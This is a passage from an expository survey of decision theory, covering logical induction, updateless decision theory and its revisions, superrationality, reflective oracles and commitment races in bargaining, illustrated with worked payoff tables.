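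Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that an agent that breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues explain that this argument assumes the bookmaker offering the bets knows only what the agent knows. A bookmaker who has worked out more of the logical consequences of that knowledge can beat even a sensible agent. Logical induction therefore requires only that nobody can *easily* exploit the agent, which depends on how simple a betting strategy is to describe and how much computation it needs.

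This gives an agent reasonable beliefs in the long run, including beliefs about its own beliefs, but its early beliefs can still be almost anything. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to treat a calculation as it treats the demonstration tosses in Version A, so that it acts as if it had updated whenever that helps. A bad first guess would then do little harm.

To choose a policy, an updateless agent needs to know what counts as an observation. A coin toss has a definite list of possible results, but thinking changes an agent's beliefs without giving it a result from such a list. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's entire belief state as the observation, so that a policy assigns an action to each possible belief state.

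At any moment, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any sentence on the list, so the inductor has no probability for it. The inductor therefore can't average over its possible future belief states, which UDT requires it to do. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed Bayesian Logical Induction, which adds rules for these very long sentences so that the inductor's changes of belief count as Bayesian updates.

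The agent must also extend its beliefs about the consequences of its actions to those long sentences. Martín Soto suggested that an agent that believes a general claim should believe each instance of it to the same extent, however long the instance is. Demski and colleagues add that the expected value of *A* + *B* should equal the sum of the expected values of *A* and *B*. They conjecture, but have not proved, that some version of these conditions would allow UDT 1.0 to work for logical uncertainty and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem.

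*Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (Soto and Demski, 2023) describes additional conditions on a logical inductor that are enough to define a version of UDT. In their later paper, Demski and colleagues say that this version was "not a very good one" and that no tiling theorem came of it. So the theorems about UDT don't yet extend to an agent that uses a logical inductor to form its beliefs about mathematics.

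### Revising the prior

Others would let an updateless agent change its prior under certain conditions. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider an agent that discovers a possibility it had never thought of. Their example is a game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive straight) or swerve. Alice faces a predictor that moves first and knows her policy. An ordinary predictor swerves if it expects her to dare regardless of its own move, and a "crazy" one always dares.

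| Alice's policy | Ordinary predictor | Crazy predictor | Value if the probability of "crazy" is *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice has never considered crazy predictors, so she plans always to dare. Then she sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her that the predictor might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, and she swerves if her answer is above 1/10. At 0.2, for example, daring is worth −2, so she swerves.

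This is different from updating. If she decides that the right prior was 0.05, she continues to dare, because that policy is worth −0.5 and swerving is worth −1. She does so even though the predictor she faces is almost certainly crazy, since an ordinary one would have foreseen her policy and swerved. She has changed her prior because of a possibility she had overlooked, but she still ignores the evidence that the predictor's move gives about which kind it is. A co-author of the proposal later explained in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the prior could also change through reflection on how to set priors.

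Open-mindedness only partly preserves UDT's endorsement of itself. Given her revised prior of 0.2, Alice is right to swerve, and a closed-minded policy would be worse. But an ordinary predictor who knows she is open-minded can get her to swerve by daring, which makes her think of crazy predictors. She then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also describe a version that refuses to revise its policy when doing so would make it exploitable, but they prefer the exploitable version because it does what is best by the prior the agent now accepts.

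They leave open when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. They suggest it would need at least one of three reasons: closed-mindedness takes less computation, staying open-minded might lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others treat the two kinds of agent differently. The last would violate the fairness assumption if both kinds of agent made the same choices. Alice's ordinary predictor doesn't violate it, because it responds only to whether she would swerve when it dares.

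The proposal also doesn't say what to believe about mathematics. An agent that first thinks of a mathematical claim when it sees the proof would have to work out how probable the claim should have seemed beforehand. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a defender of the proposal concedes that nobody knows how to do this, but says the problem affects every theory that relies on logical priors.

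### Learning every fact eventually

Demski's 2024 essay goes further and considers an agent that eventually updates on everything. He motivates this with a predictor who returns every week to ask for $100, always referring to the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent that would have paid her given the actual result. Under the prior, paying is worth an average of $4,950 a week, so UDT pays forever. Demski suspects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week, and he expects the feeling to be even stronger if she used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

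Under a rule he calls Eventual Learning, the agent at time *t* applies UDT with the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to an earlier time *f*(*t*), which advances without limit but may lag far behind *t*. Suppose the agent always uses its beliefs from 100 weeks ago. It will pay the weekly mugger for about 100 weeks and then stop, because the beliefs it uses will then include the result of the toss. If she tosses a new coin every week, it will pay every time, because those beliefs never include the latest toss. The agent therefore gets most of the benefits of UDT and also learns what sort of world it is in, so it eventually stops worrying about lizards.

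This rule does not ratify itself when judged by the original prior. At the start, the agent knows that it will stop paying after about 100 weeks, and it values each later week of payments at $4,950. It would therefore spend money to bind itself to keep paying. Demski raises this objection through an imaginary critic and replies that he knows of no theorem showing that UDT avoids self-modification either. The theorem about UDT 1.1 that he and his colleagues published the following year weakens this reply.

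His other reply is that agents may have good reason not to trust their priors. Suppose people are designing an AI system and have narrowed down their prior to two candidates. They can't tell which is correct, but the system will be able to. If it averaged over the two and never updated, the result might be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one, so they would want it to learn which is right. Demski thinks we are in a similar position toward ourselves. This is a reason to give up self-endorsement by a prior that one doesn't fully accept, but it doesn't restore self-endorsement. He also says he isn't necessarily proposing Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality.

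Such a compromise might be unnecessary if UDT had a prior under which its choices eventually agreed with those it would make after updating on any given body of evidence. Demski doesn't know whether a prior can have this property and still be broad enough for the agent to learn about problems such as counterfactual mugging. The weekly mugger shows how hard this would be, because the best choices before and after learning about the coin never come to agree.

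### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) gives a more definite proposal, in which the hypotheses in the agent's prior bargain over its policy. The paper's example is a very capable AI system that doesn't know whether people value puppies or rainbows, but will quickly find out. Each possibility has probability 1/2. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. UDT normally chooses the sensible policy of finding out what people value and making that, which is worth 95 on average.

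The trouble comes when people also care about what happens in other possible worlds. Suppose people who value puppies care just as much about puppies in the world where people value rainbows, and vice versa.

| Policy | Value if people value puppies | Value if people value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |

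UDT now always makes rainbows, even after learning that people want puppies. Geometric UDT starts from what an updateful agent would do, which is to make whatever people value. This is the fallback policy, *β*. It then chooses the policy that maximises the product of each hypothesis's gain over the fallback:

$$\prod_i \left( E[u \mid h_i, \pi] - E[u \mid h_i, \beta] \right)$$

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is a hypothesis. The chosen policy must do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis. A commenter noticed that without this condition, two losses would multiply to give a positive number. The condition rules out always making rainbows, which would lose 90 under the first hypothesis. In this example, no policy does better than the fallback under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, and the agent can keep the fallback.

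One commenter thinks UDT's original answer was right, arguing that if neither set of values depends on which world is actual, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows are worth more. Demski replies that the agent should serve people's true values, and that Geometric UDT is better by those values whatever they are. His own figures don't support the second claim, because if people truly value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them and the fallback only 100. The proposal does guarantee that neither set of values is served worse than it would be by an updateful agent.

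We can apply the method to counterfactual mugging by treating heads and tails as separate hypotheses. The agent refuses by default and adopts a policy of paying only if it does better under both hypotheses. With a single offer, that policy loses $10 if the coin lands heads and gains $100 if it lands tails, so the agent refuses. If we add a second offer with heads and tails reversed, accepting both means losing $10 on one offer and gaining $100 on the other however the coin lands, so the agent pays whenever the mugger asks.

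The result depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis that covers both results, paying has an expected gain of $45 under it, and the agent accepts the first offer by itself. Demski suggests weighting hypotheses by their probability, which makes the division matter less, but the agent would still refuse when heads and tails are separate hypotheses.

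If two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, whatever benefits one harms the other, so neither can gain and the product is always zero. Geometric UDT then ranks the fallback and a policy that would help every other hypothesis equally. If every hypothesis has an opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no policy can improve on the fallback for all of them. He suggests the agent might instead need the agreement of only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses.

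Geometric UDT keeps UDT's self-endorsement only by changing the prior used to judge policies. If no other policy does better than the agent's bargain under every hypothesis, the bargain also maximises expected utility for some set of weights on the hypotheses, which Demski calls the "fair" prior. If the agent judges itself by those weights, UDT's theorems apply to it. But these weights can differ from the agent's real beliefs, its "honest" prior. In the first version of the mugging, refusing is best only under a prior that gives heads a probability of at least 10/11. Before the toss, an agent that honestly believes the coin is fair would pay up to $45 to replace Geometric UDT with a procedure that pays in the mugging.

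## Procedures that respond to other agents' procedures

The bargaining in Geometric UDT takes place inside one agent. Separate agents have separate priors, and what one should do may depend on how the other makes decisions, even if they never have contact. If they reason alike, each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, or even as settling it. This reasoning is called acausal because neither choice causes the other.

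### Twins in separate rooms

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each decides whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the agent's payoffs, and the twin's are symmetrical.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Let *m* be the probability that the two choices match, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT, the acts are worth

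$$V(\text{cooperate}) = 3m$$

$$V(\text{defect}) = m + 5(1 - m) = 5 - 4m$$

Cooperating is better if *m* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. If *m* is 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. As with the transparent boxes, this holds only while the agent doesn't know what her twin chose. If she learned that her twin had cooperated, she would defect, because defecting would get her 5 and cooperating 3.

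CDT assigns the same probability *c* to the twin cooperating whichever act the agent chooses. Defecting is then worth 1 + 4*c* and cooperating 3*c*, so defecting is better by 1 + *c* whatever *c* is. Two perfectly matched CDT agents therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000 and also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves the $1,000 behind. The other prisoner's choice serves as the prediction, because watching a replica of someone is a way to forecast what that person will do. If *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, EDT and CDT disagree once the replica's estimated reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, which is 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. Below that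 threshold, both theories recommend defecting. The threshold of 5/7 is higher because those payoffs make defection more tempting.

Lewis would defect no matter how alike the prisoners are, because the other prisoner's choice doesn't depend causally on his. Leslie (1991) reaches the opposite conclusion from similar cases. If he has an exact double in another half of the universe and wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here. He calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw and considers it as good as causation for getting things done. Functional decision theory takes a similar view of twins. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, EDT bases decisions on spurious correlations, while CDT dismisses relevant ones. Functional decision theory counts only correlations that hold because two choices depend logically on each other.

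Soares and Fallenstein found that a CDT agent about to be copied would first modify itself to cooperate with its future copies. A commenter on *Can you control the past* observes that such a change doesn't affect correlations that already existed, so two existing copies that rewrite themselves identically tonight will still defect against each other tomorrow.

### Superrationality

In 1983, Hofstadter tried to get twenty friends to cooperate by reasoning alone, as he describes in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He asked each friend for a single move, to be played against each of the other nineteen for the payoffs above, in dollars. They could not consult each other. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

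Hofstadter argued that if reason determines the right move, it determines the same move for everyone who reasons well, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The players will then either all cooperate and get $57 each or all defect and get $19 each, and each player prefers $57. He called players *superrational* if they reason this way and rely on the others to do the same, knowing that the others rely on everyone else too. His argument applies even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes.

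Superrational players may need to randomise. In another of Hofstadter's examples, twenty people can each send a telegram to claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person sends one. If they are all certain to do the same thing, nobody wins. If each rolls a die to send a telegram with probability 1/20, there is a 38% chance that somebody wins. A player whose die says not to send a telegram is tempted to send one anyway, because otherwise she has no chance. Hofstadter answers that someone who would give in never really decided to follow the die. Updateless theorists give the same kind of answer to an agent that has already seen the mugger's coin land heads.

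Yudkowsky presents timeless decision theory as a formal version of superrationality. The theory represents an agent's choice as the output of an abstract computation, which may run in several places. If the twin runs the same computation, its output determines both moves. An agent following the theory therefore compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. The LessWrong essay *Hofstadter's Superrationality* finds the core of this idea in Hofstadter's remark that his letter called for reasoning, not a choice.

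One objection is that agents are seldom similar enough for the argument to apply. Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Even the cooperators didn't share his reasoning. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international magazine to record him as a defector. When two people make the same move for unrelated reasons, neither one's deliberation is much evidence about the other's.

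But the similarity doesn't have to extend to everybody. Suppose a player thinks that *k* of the other nineteen will reason exactly as she does and that the rest will defect regardless. Cooperating earns her 3*k* dollars and defecting earns her $19, so she should cooperate if *k* is at least 7. Hofstadter's results suggest that few groups of friends would contain that many people who reason alike. Programs copied from a common source might easily meet the condition.

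Doubt about whether other agents reason similarly can also reinforce itself. Hofstadter describes a game in which each of twenty people may press a button for a sure $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. The expected value of refraining is about $826 if each of the others has a 1% chance of pressing, $377 at 5%, and less than $100 above about 11%. A player who notices herself hesitating has evidence that the others are hesitating, which gives her more reason to press, and they can work this out too. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and observes that clever players may succumb to it sooner than slow ones.

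### An endorsement that depends on what others run

In these games, the players' procedures are fixed, and the question is how similar they are. If agents can inspect each other's procedures before they play, an agent also has to consider how the others will respond to the procedure it adopts. Suppose three procedures are available for the Prisoner's Dilemma: always cooperating, always defecting, and cooperating only with exact copies of oneself.

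| Agent's procedure | Other always cooperates | Other always defects | Other cooperates only with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate only with copies | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If the other agent always defects, no procedure does better than always defecting, so an agent that always defects has no reason to change. If the other agent switches to cooperating only with copies of itself, always defecting recommends its own replacement, because adopting the other agent's new procedure would raise the payoff from 1 to 3. The first agent's preferences and its beliefs about the game are the same in both cases.

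We therefore have to test the procedures together. If *T*<sub>i</sub> is agent *i*'s procedure and *T*<sub>−i</sub> stands for everyone else's, a set of procedures is stable when

$$V_i(T_i,\, T_{-i}) \ge V_i(T_i',\, T_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } T_i'$$

This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Here the choices are procedures. Two agents that always defect meet the condition, and so do two that cooperate only with copies of themselves. The second pair earns three times as much, but meeting the condition is not by itself a reason to prefer it.

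According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, the idea behind functional decision theory is that we should measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. The table shows that the result of this measure depends on what the other agents are doing.

UDT's self-endorsement is also a weaker condition than equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each agent's procedure must be a best response to the procedures the others actually run. The theorem about UDT 1.1 evaluates policies by the agent's own prior, which includes beliefs about other agents that may be false. Two updateless agents can therefore each endorse their own procedure while both are mistaken about the other.

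A procedure that cooperates only with copies of itself defects against a program that would behave identically but contains one extra line of code, so it creates the kind of environment that the fairness assumption excludes. A more reasonable procedure would cooperate with any agent that was going to cooperate with it. To follow that rule, an agent has to predict another agent that is trying to predict it.

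### Agents that predict each other

If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other's simulation of itself, so neither finishes. Even if they could finish, in some games, such as Matching Pennies, no pair of definite choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly.

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A query names a program *M* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *M* returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle *O* must satisfy

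$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 1$$

$$P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 0$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. This lets it handle a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of returning 1 is above one half, then returns the opposite of the answer. If that probability were above one half, the oracle would answer 1 and the program would always return 0. If it were below one half, the program would always return 1. The only consistent probability is one half, which the oracle can produce by giving each answer half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that answers all such queries consistently, as long as the programs are certain to halt and return 0 or 1.

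A causal agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it writes a program *E* that simulates the consequences of each act and returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

The expected value of this quantity is above one half exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half and performs the act the oracle returns. The simulated world may contain other agents that choose the same way, and they need no special treatment.

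Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choices then form a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each agent shows heads half the time. Each has accurate beliefs about the other's probabilities and, given those beliefs, cannot gain by choosing differently. The result connects mutual prediction with the ratifiable mixtures that Joyce and Gibbard defended for single choices.

Accurate prediction doesn't make these agents cooperate. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, divide the payoffs by 5 and let act 1 be defecting. If the other cooperates with probability *c*, *E* returns 1 with probability

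$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 + c}{10}$$

This is never below 0.6, so the oracle always names defection. Both agents defect, and both correctly foresee it. To get 3 instead of 1, they would need a decision theory that considers what the other agent would do if their own choice were different.

The model also leaves out a coordination problem. Many games have several equilibria, and for each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. The agents never disagree about which equilibrium they are in, because they all consult the same oracle. Without a shared oracle, agents have to form their own expectations about each other, and they may settle on procedures that belong to different equilibria.

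### Both sides commit

Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) describes how this can turn into disaster. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and disregard how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms to whoever is still deciding. In Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

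A small bargaining problem shows why an updateless agent might want to commit before it learns anything about the other agent. Two agents can share $10. Each demands $8, $5 or $2, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than $10. Each agent's prior gives a 70% chance that the other will work out the first agent's policy and make the best demand in response, and a 30% chance that the other has committed to demanding $8 whatever happens.

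| Policy | Other responds to it (70%) | Other has fixed on $8 (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand $8 whatever the other does | $8 | $0 | $5.60 |
| Demand $5 whatever the other does | $5 | $0 | $3.50 |
| Take what the other leaves | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |

An agent that will take what is left gives the other a reason to demand $8, so under this prior the best policy is to demand $8 and stick to it. Two updateless agents with this prior both adopt that policy and get nothing. When they meet, each may see that the other will not move and that $2 would be better than nothing. But an updateless agent evaluates settling by its prior, under which a policy of settling is worth $2 and a policy of holding out is worth $5.60. Holding out remains the better policy unless the prior probability of an immovable opponent is above 75%.

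Superrational agents would avoid this outcome, because if each knew that the other would adopt the same policy, demanding $8 would yield nothing and demanding $5 would yield $5. The agents in the example have the same prior and procedure, but each models the other as either responding to it or ignoring it, never as reasoning the way it does. Acausal cooperation therefore depends heavily on each agent recognizing that the other reasons as it does, and two agents with different designs may lack that recognition.

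*The Commitment Races problem* explains that an agent in such a race is behind if it learns about the other's commitments before making its own, regardless of clock time. It may learn about them just by thinking about what the other is likely to do. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it early, when they have thought least. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't really bind himself.

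Well-meant commitments can conflict too. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other any above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. For example, suppose agents A and B are dividing $10, but B has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains and gives each of them $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is $10 for A and $5 for B, so A gets $6.67 and B gets $3.33. If each agent commits to the standard that favours it, their demands total $11.67, and each considers the other a bully.

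Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents who foresee this problem may commit before they are wise enough to choose well. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each benefits from committing before the others. He says threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people because reputation restrains people and they can't easily bind themselves. An AI system might bind itself by altering its code. He thinks the stakes justify much more thought about how to prevent disaster, though he doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome.

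### The value of learning and the value of commitment

Soto generalises the problem in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An agent whose actions depend on a piece of information can respond well to whatever it finds, but others who foresee that dependence may exploit it. For example, they may demand $8 because they know the agent will accept whatever is left. An agent that ignores the information is safe from this, but it has to rely on a prior that may be badly wrong. Agents therefore face a trade-off between learning and commitment for every fact they might learn, including mathematical facts.

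Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use, the same problem arises when it makes that decision. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence as before. If it doesn't, the agent is updateless and has to make the decision by its prior.

Yudkowsky objected in the discussion that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. An updateless agent responds to new facts as its past self would have wanted, so knowing more doesn't bring it into conflict with its earlier plan. It should never need to stay ignorant unless someone punishes it specifically for knowing. Soto agrees and says his argument was never about refusing to look. An updateless agent can read every fact, but its prior still has to determine which facts will affect its acts, and no rule for doing this is best regardless of what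 the agent believes.

Suppose a third agent in the bargaining problem assigns a 50% probability to facing an opponent that responds to its policy, 40% to one that always demands $5, and 10% to one that always demands $8. Demanding $5 then has an expected value of $4.50, compared with $4 for demanding $8 and $3.20 for taking what is left, so this agent demands $5. If it meets one of the earlier agents, which demands $8, their demands total $13 and both get nothing. Each agent still endorses its policy by its own prior, so self-ratification doesn't prevent the loss.

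Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to avoid such waste. Soto thinks this confidence rests on a misleading comparison, because a more capable Go player beats humans more easily but has no easier time beating a copy of itself. More capable negotiators may get better both at cooperating and at taking a larger share. It is an open question which effect will be greater, and neither side offers evidence that would settle it.

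A commenter proposes a compromise in which agents update on their own calculations but not on their observations. By its own standard, such an agent would never do worse for thinking clearly, so it would have no reason to commit before thinking. It would still pay an ordinary counterfactual mugger, whose coin it observes, but it would refuse if the mugger used a digit of pi that it had calculated. Soto doubts that the two kinds of information can be sharply separated, and he worries more about agents that don't adopt the compromise. If an agent calculates that its opponent will demand $8 and treats this as settled, it will take the remaining $2, and an opponent that foresees this will demand $8. The commenter would accept some such losses to avoid the confusion of ignoring one's own calculations.

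Defenders of open-minded updatelessness, which lets an agent revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities, make a more limited reply. If the agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded would be harmful, such as opponents who would exploit it, the theory can recommend against staying open-minded. If it knows of none, treating open-mindedness as harmful would be arbitrary. This reply answers the charge that the theory ignores the trade-off, but the decision still depends on the agent's present beliefs about other agents, and Soto locates the difficulty in that dependence.

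In the same discussion, a commenter points out that a "sophisticated" chooser, which makes plans only after predicting what it will later do, never departs from its plans even though it refuses to pay the mugger. Wei Dai replies that this chooser still doesn't endorse itself, because before the toss it would turn itself into an agent that pays. By stability, Soto means this self-endorsement, and the commenter asks whether lacking it is really a fault. Soto finds it appealing to choose the policy that is best in advance, but now thinks other considerations count against doing so, since updateless agents may do worse on average in complex environments, where bad priors trap them and they fail to coordinate.

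Agents might also limit the damage from a clash instead of preventing it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) first argued that an agent could escape the race by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to a narrower claim, that a small overlap between two commitments need not escalate into disaster. For example, B could accept A's demand for $6.67 75% of the time and otherwise refuse to deal. A would then expect $5, no more than B thinks fair, so A would gain nothing by demanding more than that. B would expect $2.50, and together they would lose a quarter of the $10 on average instead of all of it. But this works only if A has not already committed to punishing anyone who refuses $3.33.
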